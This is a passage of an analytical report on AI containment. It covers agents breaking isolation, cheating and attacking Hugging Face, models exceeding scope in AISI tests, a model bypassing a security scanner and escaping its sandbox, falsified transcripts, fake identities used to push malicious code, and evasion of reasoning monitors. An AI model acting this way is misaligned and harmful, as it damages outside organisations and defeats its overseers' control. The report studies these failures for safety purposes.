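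The agents looked for a way to cheat because their tasks were hopeless. Within hours, the board had a general method for producing the correct answers, and any agent could have used it and submitted its answer. The agents carried on because they had read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI ran no such check, but most of the agents' work over the following days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was meant to get past one.

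The agents had thus formed a wrong theory about something OpenAI hadn't told them. The theory did more damage than the truth would have, since an agent that knew the truth could have cheated quietly and stopped. The behaviour also closely fits apparent-success-seeking, because the agents already had answers that would score and wanted them to look honestly earned. It was much more flexible than Sonnet 4.5's early stopping, because when one approach failed, agents tried another.

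Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. Ninety-seven mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other runs, and 66 mentioned gaining access or infrastructure that everyone could use. Twenty-five had an assignment from another agent, and only 21 mentioned helping peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the gap between mentioning the scorer and mentioning helping peers is large.

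Helpfulness did more to keep the joint work going. Agents routinely posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any agents free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own runs so that the others could learn from the results. Organisers looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run. After being pressed to keep its promise, it wrote "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice" and apparently went ahead.

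This generosity had limits. An agent that had proposed one line of risky experiments cancelled its own experiment a few minutes before submitting it, because it judged the danger to its task too high. Many of the volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they saw little to lose in helping.

OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training. It teaches its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases during training, the models used improvised channels when the tool was off. If that explanation is right, the training that makes agents useful as a team also weakened the isolation of agents that were supposed to work alone.

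The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. At least one other agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did. Some took their concerns to the board instead. While the group was breaking into other people's systems, one agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another member objected that this would be social engineering.

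This at least partly supports Redwood Research's warning that contact between copies could make their motivations more coordinated. An agent alone with an impossible task might also have cheated, but agents that used the board found a plan, a division of labour and other agents that treated the plan as normal.

### The persistent model and GPT-5.6 Sol

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the attackers ran on the persistent research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale, so a difference in size is unlikely to explain the gap.

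The published counts don't show how many of the tens of thousands of agents ran on each model, so the persistent model could account for 95% of the attackers partly because more agents ran on it. The investigators' search for agents that reached the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the persistent model and 122 from Sol. If about 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, then very roughly 29% of the Sol agents that reached the board were attackers (35 of 122), compared with 62% for the persistent model (665 of 1,074).

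On these figures, an agent on the persistent model was about twice as likely to join once it had found the board. The estimate for Sol is sensitive to small changes in the share, since it would be 17% with a share of 3% and 40% with a share of 7%. The two groups may also have had different budgets, tasks or starting times.

Their roles differed too. Agents on the persistent model developed the main chain of attack. One Sol agent reproduced a step that another agent had worked out, and another read a small amount of protected data using access it found on the board. Sol agents could evidently make good use of what others had discovered, but the reports don't show whether they would have got as far alone.

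As with evaluation awareness, training may matter more here than size. Persistence and teamwork are useful when an agent has a solvable task and an official way to cooperate. In July, they probably made each agent more likely to find the others and stay to help.

### What the investigators could and couldn't see

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their remit excluded the messages from May, the decisions of OpenAI's staff, and the attack on the company's own systems after 13 July. They saw only one transcript from before the 6 July wipe.

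The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. By the end of the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to hold roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By the end of the third, they had about 1,300, which captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Their conclusions changed considerably as the data grew, and OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way when they finished.

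OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It withheld details of how it had trained the persistent model, along with some quantities. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting such reviews influenced some judgment calls in drafting.

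The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The test also overrepresented stretches with many clock readings. The order of events over days is therefore reliable, but the estimated hour at which a particular agent joined may be wrong.

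A more serious weakness is that people read only a small part of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better-hidden ones could not be ruled out. The large counts are probably sound because they rest on a near-complete record of the board, but claims about motives should be treated with more caution.

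### Gradual, abrupt or badly built?

The case for gradual failure rests on the two months before the attack. Agents first left a stray file, and later a request. They then exchanged messages, reached the internet and took control of an internal service. OpenAI's staff saw signs of this in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Stopping the evaluation at the June alert would have ended it 14 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers.

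However, a list of first occurrences tends to look like an escalation, because harder things usually happen later even if nothing becomes more common. OpenAI also compiled this list in hindsight. Better evidence would be the share of each model's runs, week by week, in which agents made contact or left their sandbox. A steady rise from April to July would support the view that isolation fails gradually. The closest published figures come from a single training run and are mixed, with contact staying flat while serious contact rose sharply.

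The abrupt reading rests on 11 July, when participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Few organisations that first looked that morning could have understood and stopped it in time. But neither report suggests that the models themselves changed between 8 and 13 July. Participation rose quickly because agents shared what they found, as in the earlier calculation where one agent's discovery spreads through a fleet. The episode shows how fast isolation can collapse once a channel exists, but not how steeply the risk rises with capability. To find that out, researchers would have to run successive models in the same environment and see whether participation jumps from one model to the next.

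The remaining possibility is that OpenAI built the environment badly and that capability had little to do with it. Thousands of supposedly separate agents could all write to one shared service, and many of them had impossible tasks. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of circumstances. Bad design explains the first board very well, since leaving a note takes little skill. It explains July less well, because after the rebuild closed the known routes, agents found new ones through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker had known about. It also doesn't explain why so many agents joined in, or why Sol agents apparently did so less often in the same environment.

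If older and weaker models behaved much the same way when researchers gave them a shared service and impossible tasks, the infrastructure would be the main cause. If they only left a few notes, capability would matter more. Repeating the July evaluation with only solvable tasks would show how much of the behaviour the impossible tasks caused.

For now, the evidence up to 8 July best fits a gradual failure and what followed best fits a sudden one, with poor infrastructure making both possible. OpenAI had enough warning to prevent the attack but did not act on it in time. The most informative experiment would be to run the persistent model again in a repaired copy of the environment. But OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and in August neither the investigators nor the company's own researchers could run it.

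## Do newer models break out of their limits more often than older ones?

Newer models are much better at getting past barriers, but they don't consistently try more often. In a UK government test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exceeded its assignment more than four times as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's own tests, Astra exceeded its assignment much less often than Sol.

A fair comparison would give each model the same task, instructions, tools and safeguards, with the same time and number of attempts. The time allowed matters, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability and even how fast the best models appear to improve. Researchers also have to search each model's records equally thoroughly. Ideally, they would count attempts to break out separately from successes. None of the comparisons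 below meets all these conditions.

### Three OpenAI models in one simulation

AISI came closest to answering this in a test it published on 28 September 2026. It gave three OpenAI models a simulated security assignment and recorded how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install. The software was outside the assignment's scope. GPT-5.5 never completed the attack, Sol did in 6.3% of runs and Astra did in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

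AISI tested Astra before its public release and switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity. No live system was involved, so the percentages measure how often agents exceeded their instructions, not how often they escaped a sandbox. The scenario also put pressure on the model, since AISI first gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The rate for ordinary work could be very different.

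Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, so the automated reply may have inflated Astra's rate. But permission doesn't fully explain the attacks, because Astra still occasionally completed one on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

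The rates also combine how often a model tries to break out with how often its attempts succeed. Sol's 6.3% could mean that it tried in most runs and usually failed, or that it rarely tried and usually succeeded. In the first case, Astra could have reached 29.2% by being more skilled, without trying more often.

Help Net Security doesn't report how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that produces both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With 48 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 18–43% for Astra, 2–17% for Sol and 0–7% for GPT-5.5. The rise from Sol to Astra would then be hard to explain by chance, but the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol could easily be noise.

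Three results, one of them zero, can't show how the rate changes with capability. If the rate rose by the same number of percentage points again, the next model would complete an attack in 52% of runs. If the odds grew by the same factor again, it would do so in 72%. If the rate had levelled off, it would stay near 29%. All three forecasts fit the results, and all assume that each release is an equal step in capability.

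A single upgrade from Sol to Astra would have pushed the breach rate past 20%, the level at which the developer in the earlier example considers breaches common. That would count as abrupt failure if the developer upgraded without testing. But AISI found the problem before the release, so even a jump this large can be detected in advance.

### From never to always

Another AISI test shows a much sharper change, but only in ability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agent is told to take administrative control of the research part of the network, so an agent that succeeds is following instructions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2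 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The jump from no successes to 11 out of 11 in one generation is about as abrupt as possible. All-or-nothing scoring may account for part of it, because it doesn't show how close Sol came to succeeding.

The time limit also affects when the jump appears. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half of its runs, and much of the jump would have appeared one version later. Success rates alone also hide the gain in speed, because the two Astra models succeeded equally often even though the newer one needed only about a third of the time.

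Zero Energy was easier than a real network in some ways. It had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Some of Astra's advantage may have come from making better use of that error. The results therefore don't show that Astra can take over any well-defended company, but they do show that a barrier can stop every attempt by one model and none by its successor.

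### OpenAI's tests point the other way

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on several tests of whether a model respects restrictions. OpenAI ran the tests without the outer safeguards it uses in its products. For one test, it took very hard problems from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July attack on Hugging Face, and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

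One test used ordinary workplace scenarios in which models ran into a barrier, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also gave the models access to a message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Both nearly always found the board, but only Sol followed the instructions.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
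|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% | – |
| AISI: took over Zero Energy, as assigned | – | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI: attacked a forbidden shortcut | – | 55.4% | 0% | – |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a warning | – | 64% | 19% | – |
| OpenAI: followed improper instructions on a message board | – | 52% | 0% | – |

OpenAI counted all attacks on the shortcut, including failed ones, while AISI's first test counted only completed attacks. This difference could explain why their results seem to conflict, since Sol might try more often and Astra might finish more often. It can't be the whole explanation, because a model has to try in order to succeed, and Astra evidently did try in AISI's simulation.

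Training probably explains some of the difference. OpenAI developed the shortcut test after the July attack. It says it did not build training exercises to target the test, but its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave the test's own infrastructure alone, but not other people's software. The shortcut test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that a score of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

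Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised the tests, a concern the publication Transformer raised when the model came out. AISI calls this the main limitation of its own simulation. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation might behave unusually well, or it might consider an attack harmless because no real people would be hurt, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for omitting the unfavourable outside findings from its launch announcement, although the system card included them.

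The comparison closest to ordinary work used more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. In a simulation of how Astra would handle them, it received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol, though such behaviour was very rare for both. OpenAI identified it by examining the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because reviewers could see less of its misbehaviour.

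Even if all of the improvement is real, it is a reduction in the rate of serious cases per run. A developer who replaced Sol with Astra and doubled the number of runs would expect about as many serious cases as before.

### A model that kept trying

The tests can become outdated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use by OpenAI's staff, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations, designed for shorter work, had not caught.

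When earlier models hit a restriction in their sandbox, they usually stopped and returned to the user. This model often looked for a workaround. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the public submission, but this one found a flaw in its sandbox after about an hour and submitted the results on GitHub.

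In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model found a way around the scanner. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was bypassing the scanner.

An agent's breach rate can rise steeply just because it searches for longer. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of finding a flaw in each minute of searching and needs an hour on average. It gets through about 8% of the time if it stops after five minutes, 63% if it searches for an hour, and 98% if it searches for four hours, even though it is equally good at searching in each case. An evaluation that stops every run after five minutes would measure about 8% in all three cases.

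OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, so it also trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately, and it can pause the session and alert the user. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

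Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This evidence is limited because the replays tested problems OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. It published that statement the same day it linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, but the statement covered only this model's internal deployment.

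The contest is useful for comparing generations because old and new models faced the same obstacle. But it is a single anecdote, and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts either made. The contest still suggests that a barrier can work for years partly because agents don't try for long enough, and that a developer may not notice this until an agent keeps trying.

### Why incident counts can't settle it

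Accidents on the live internet are more realistic than simulations but much harder to compare. In July 2026, AISI carried out 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

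Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. Mythos 5 and Sol come from different companies, so the gap between their rates isn't a difference between generations.

The runs also weren't independent. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and files that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI (2026), one of Sol's two actions involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Sol's rate might have been lower if it had run alone.

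The test conditions made attacks on real targets more likely. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, and it did not tell the agents what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The programmer Simon Willison was not at all surprised that agents began attacking real targets under these conditions. AISI agrees that its choices contributed, but adds that some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

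AISI considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. This is weak evidence that older models caused less trouble under similar conditions. It would be stronger if someone had searched the older models' transcripts as carefully as the newer models'. AISI's audit of its past evaluations could show whether older models behaved the same way without anyone noticing.

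After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed records of about 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found three organisations whose systems Claude models had entered without permission. It later disclosed a fourth, which makes the rate about one organisation per 35,000 runs. AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted organisations entered, while AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. Most of Anthropic's runs may also have given the agent no opportunity to reach a real organisation.

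Some of these agents faced no working barrier. Help Net Security reports that the first three Anthropic cases followed a configuration error that left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI describes a similar error at Irregular, a security company that tests its models. The agents had been told that they had no internet access. The invented name of one target matched a real website, and a model attacked that site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. The model needed only a basic security flaw to get in. The case provides little evidence about how well a working barrier would hold, though a weaker model might have failed to enter the site.

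Running more agents will also produce more incidents at the same breach rate, and better detection can make breaches look more common. If investigators read 90% of this year's transcripts but only 10% of last year's, they will find nine times as many cases per run even if the agents behave the same way. In October, OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It found these cases during a broad review that began after the July attack, so the number depends on how thoroughly the company searched as well as on what the agents did.

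### The September pause and the models that followed

In September, after OpenAI had reduced its agents' connections to the internet, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

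During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Some services had kept limited connections for tasks such as logging in and recording data. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them. OpenAI says it did not find a route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

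These agents had instructions to escape, so the exercise, like Zero Energy, measured ability. Giving an older model the same assignment would show how much of that ability was new. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which suggests that the repairs after July left many weaknesses in place.

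OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access. This should mean fewer incidents, but it will make later comparisons harder. If the next model causes fewer breaches than Astra did, the reason could be the stronger barrier, better behaviour or both.

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Evidently, a newer model can fall short on this measure even if it isn't a new generation.

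The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. But GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which resembles apparent-success-seeking. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

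Thezvi argues that similar scores mean developers are falling behind, because as models improve, the evaluations become more misleading and the challenge grows. The challenge grows even if the scores are accurate. If GPT-6.2 Astra tries to exceed its limits as often as GPT-6 Astra but needs a third of the time to get past a barrier, more of its attempts will succeed before anyone can stop them.

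## How much time does isolation buy, and is it worth having?

The time gained by repairing isolation depends on how many times harder the repair makes a breach. At the recent pace of progress, making a breach four times harder adds about eight months. Those months are worth having if the developer uses them to remove the AI's unwanted drive and an early failure would do little damage. They are worth much less if the barrier mainly makes everyone forget the drive.

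### Converting hours into months

Consider again a barrier that would take a skilled person 16 hours to get past. If a repair raises that to 64 hours, an agent's time horizon has to double twice to make up the difference. With a doubling every four months, a figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the repair buys eight months. The general formula is:

months bought = doubling time × log₂(new difficulty ÷ old difficulty)

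Suppose a second repair adds another 48 hours. The barrier then takes 112 hours, only 1.75 times as long as before, so this repair buys 3.2 months.

| Repair | Difficulty if each adds 48 hours | Months bought | Difficulty if each multiplies by four | Months bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 hours | 8.0 | 64 hours | 8 |
| Second | 112 hours | 3.2 | 256 hours | 8 |
| Third | 160 hours | 2.1 | 1,024 hours | 8 |
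| Fourth | 208 hours | 1.5 | 4,096 hours | 8 |

Repairs that each add a fixed amount of protection last for less and less time, because agents' abilities grow exponentially. If a team needs ten weeks to build each 48-hour repair, it falls behind at the third, which lasts about nine weeks.

Slower progress would make every repair last longer. If the horizon doubled every eight months, the first repair would last 16 months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to harden.

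The formula gives the same answer for all three success curves discussed earlier, because each depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the agent's horizon. A repair that quadruples the difficulty delays the whole curve by eight months but leaves it just as steep, so it can't turn an abrupt failure into a gradual one.

If developers upgrade to a new model every six months, a repair that makes the barrier last 3.2 months longer has about a 54% chance of holding against one more model than the old barrier would have. Otherwise, it holds against the same number. Developers are also unlikely to know the barrier's difficulty well. If they believe the barrier takes 64 hours to get past and it actually takes 16, they have eight months less than they think.

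### Which repairs multiply?

Adding layers of isolation protects much less against a capable agent than against a weak one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recommends stacking defences so that all of them would have to fail before an incident occurred. A weak agent that gets through each of four independent layers 1% of the time gets through all four once in 100 million attempts. But a more capable successor that gets through each layer 80% of the time gets through all four 41% of the time.

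The hours for each layer add up, so four 16-hour layers make a 64-hour barrier, which lasts eight months longer than a single layer. The developer needs 16 layers to gain another eight months, and 64 to gain eight more after that.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such repair, made after the July attack. The company redesigned its network controls so that compromising one workload or service would not by itself give an agent unauthorised internet access. If an agent now needs two equally hard compromises instead of one, the work doubles, which adds four months.

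Removing flaws can multiply the time it takes to find a way out. Suppose an environment contains 12 equally well-hidden flaws, any of which would let an agent out, and a skilled person needs 16 hours on average to find one. If the developer fixes nine of them, the search takes 64 hours. Fixing three-quarters of the remaining flaws quadruples the time again, as long as new software doesn't introduce more. Removing a shared service, which OpenAI also did in some cases, closes that route to agents of any ability.

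The delay from context isolation is better measured in models than in hours. In the hidden-checker example, each new model noticed one more clue than the last, and the agent misbehaved once it had noticed six. Deleting a clue that the agent would have noticed always delays the misbehavior by one model, so the benefit of each deletion doesn't shrink as models improve. If five or fewer clues remain, the agent never reaches the threshold, provided that its starting odds don't change.

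### One discovery can cancel two years

These calculations assume that each agent has to find its own way through the barrier. If one agent leaves a note that reduces the remaining work from 64 hours to one hour, the barrier loses six doublings, or 24 months of protection, against every agent that can read the note. The loss is the same whether the developer built up the barrier by adding or by multiplying.

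Deleting the note may not help for long. In a harmless example, the long-running OpenAI model published its contest results without permission. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen its method. Six later record submissions cited the withdrawn one, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A way out of a sandbox might spread differently, but a developer would be unwise to count on being able to retract it. Fixing the flaw that a note describes is safer than deleting the note.

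### Will a better fix arrive in time?

The best reason to use isolation to gain time is that training may improve while isolation still works. Anthropic found some evidence of such improvement when it investigated the four intrusions by its models. It simulated the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

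Anthropic also studied biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced this behaviour on a test that the model had not trained on. The company is cautious about the results, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Even at a 30% rate, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one severely harmful action.

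Partial improvements of this size also buy a large fleet surprisingly little time. Take 1,000 agents with a constant failure rate, and ask when the chance of at least one breach reaches 50%. Reducing the share of agents that try from 80% to 30% delays that date by less than a month. To gain the eight months that quadrupling the barrier provides, training would have to reduce the share to about 0.4%. (With the declining failure rate, the delay is about six weeks and the required share is 1.5%.)

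Training matters more once agents get through a barrier on every attempt, because the breach rate then equals the share of runs in which they try. The developer can reduce that rate only by making agents less inclined to try or by replacing the barrier.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) doubts that alignment will necessarily keep ahead. He describes weaknesses in both main training approaches. Rewarding good behaviour works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face attack, for instance, agents did not manipulate people but still broke into computers. The other approach gives a model good examples to generalise from, but further training on very hard goals can teach it to bend its principles until they permit what the goal requires. Pachocki favours scaling further only when there is confidence in safety, and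 hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### What work can continue?

Isolation also lets developers keep using agents while they look for a fix. After the July attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before letting it resume, and prioritized moving safety and alignment research to more secure environments. If isolation had not been good enough to restart that research, the pause would have delayed the fix too.

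OpenAI reported that the protection was very expensive and delayed its research, including by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. Most of this expense is easier to justify for an agent that might attack another company than for one that stops early.

Developers who expect the agents themselves to produce the fix may get plausible work that doesn't help, because alignment research is often hard to check and an agent may be trying only to look successful. In his Redwood Research essay on fitness-seeking AIs, Alex Mallen calls this "Potemkin work". He thinks it would slow safety research more than capability research, where experiments and benchmarks quickly show whether something works. Eight months of such research may be worth less than eight months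 of careful human work, and capability could improve faster than the fix.

### Learning from limited failures

OpenAI's broader case for continuing to use imperfect systems rests on iterative deployment, which means releasing them in stages and learning from each stage. The company used to expect advanced AI to arrive in one jump. It thought it could prepare only by treating existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, so it initially withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, OpenAI says, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety," since it also reveals how people misuse the systems and gives society time to adapt.

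The pause and retraining of the long-running model show how this is supposed to work. OpenAI says that the model's better results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. It argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," so testing before release has to go together with monitoring and the ability to pause.

This is a good argument if failure is gradual, but if it is abrupt, the first failure we learn from may also cause most of the damage. A limited release still helps when the jump happens within a single agent, because a few users encounter it before everyone else. It helps much less when the jump comes from agents sharing discoveries, since a small trial fleet may never reach the size at which sharing accelerates.

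Somebody also has to act on the lesson. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared an earlier OpenAI statement to an oil company's promise to change course once climate change becomes a crisis. Commercial interest could lead such a company to keep waiting for final proof of danger that never arrives. OpenAI kept the evaluation running after the alert of 27 June, which suggests that the worry applies to small warnings too.

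### What isolation hides

When a developer hides the cue that triggers a model's bad habit, users stop seeing the habit and complaining about it, so the people who could retrain the model have less reason to do so. The habit is more likely to go uncorrected when one company builds the scaffold and another trains the model, as with Cognition and Anthropic, although Cognition did publish what it found.

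Tests may not reveal the problem either. A Redwood Research essay argues that a good result on an alignment assessment is reassuring only if the assessment would reliably have detected misbehaviour. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not show how severe Mythos 5's later actions would be. The company's tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

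If isolation fails gradually, the habit reappears in a few runs and the developer is again under pressure to fix it. An abrupt failure would bring the habit back everywhere at once, perhaps in agents doing much more important work than when the developer hid it.

However, a poor attempt to fix the model itself can hide more than isolation does. Mallen warns that repeatedly training against the misbehaviour developers notice can favour models whose motives are longer-term and harder to see. If a developer removes the barrier in a test, a habit that isolation suppressed should reappear, but a motive that training has taught the model to conceal may not. Isolation is therefore better than a rushed repair, provided that the developer keeps testing the model without isolation.

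### The cost of keeping an agent misinformed

False information can also remove restraints an agent would otherwise have. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions wrongly said the model had no internet access. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the systems were real, although it carried on in most reruns. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 held back only when the evidence was unambiguous. Knowing the truth wouldn't restrain every agent, but a developer who relies on a false description loses the restraint it would have placed on some.

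Deceiving an agent may also make it stop trusting its developers. Mallen argues that developers should describe rewards honestly, because agents that learn during use will probably discover a lie and stop believing later descriptions. The same concern plausibly applies to Cognition's false token limit. Hiding the token countdown, as Anthropic recommends for Fable 5, is safer because it tells the model nothing false. If isolation fails suddenly, the difference between hiding and lying could be large, since an agent that discovers one lie might doubt several other statements that its developer relies on.

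### Fixing what customers notice

Commercial pressure will remove some unwanted drives without help from isolation. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour described in his Redwood Research essay would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both predictions are for tasks as hard for 2027 models as his tasks were for the models he used. He was more confident that models would improve on early stopping than on overselling.

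These predictions allow a rough estimate of whether a fix would arrive within eight months. If the chance of a fix arriving were the same each month until one arrived (an assumption Greenblatt does not make), an eight-month barrier installed when he wrote would have had about a 55% chance of lasting until the behaviour was greatly reduced and about a 33% chance of lasting until it was virtually eliminated.

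Greenblatt thinks, however, that similar misbehaviour will very likely persist in work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree and neither a program nor a quick human review can settle the matter. A company can satisfy most customers by collecting well-graded examples of tasks that are easy to verify, but this may not help safety research much. More general training methods might carry over to hard-to-check work, though he expects them to do little against a model that is scheming. Overall, he thinks commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch".

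Isolation could make this bias worse. If it removes the failures customers see and leaves the ones they can't, developers have less commercial reason to fix the remaining drive, even though it is no less dangerous. A developer would then be falsely reassured if isolation fails gradually, and would have no fix at all if it fails abruptly.

The early evidence on Greenblatt's predictions is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra exceeded its limits less often than Sol. But Sol also came out after he wrote, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, METR caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. Greenblatt's experience was mostly with Anthropic's models, so these results don't directly test his forecast.

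### Motives that change after release

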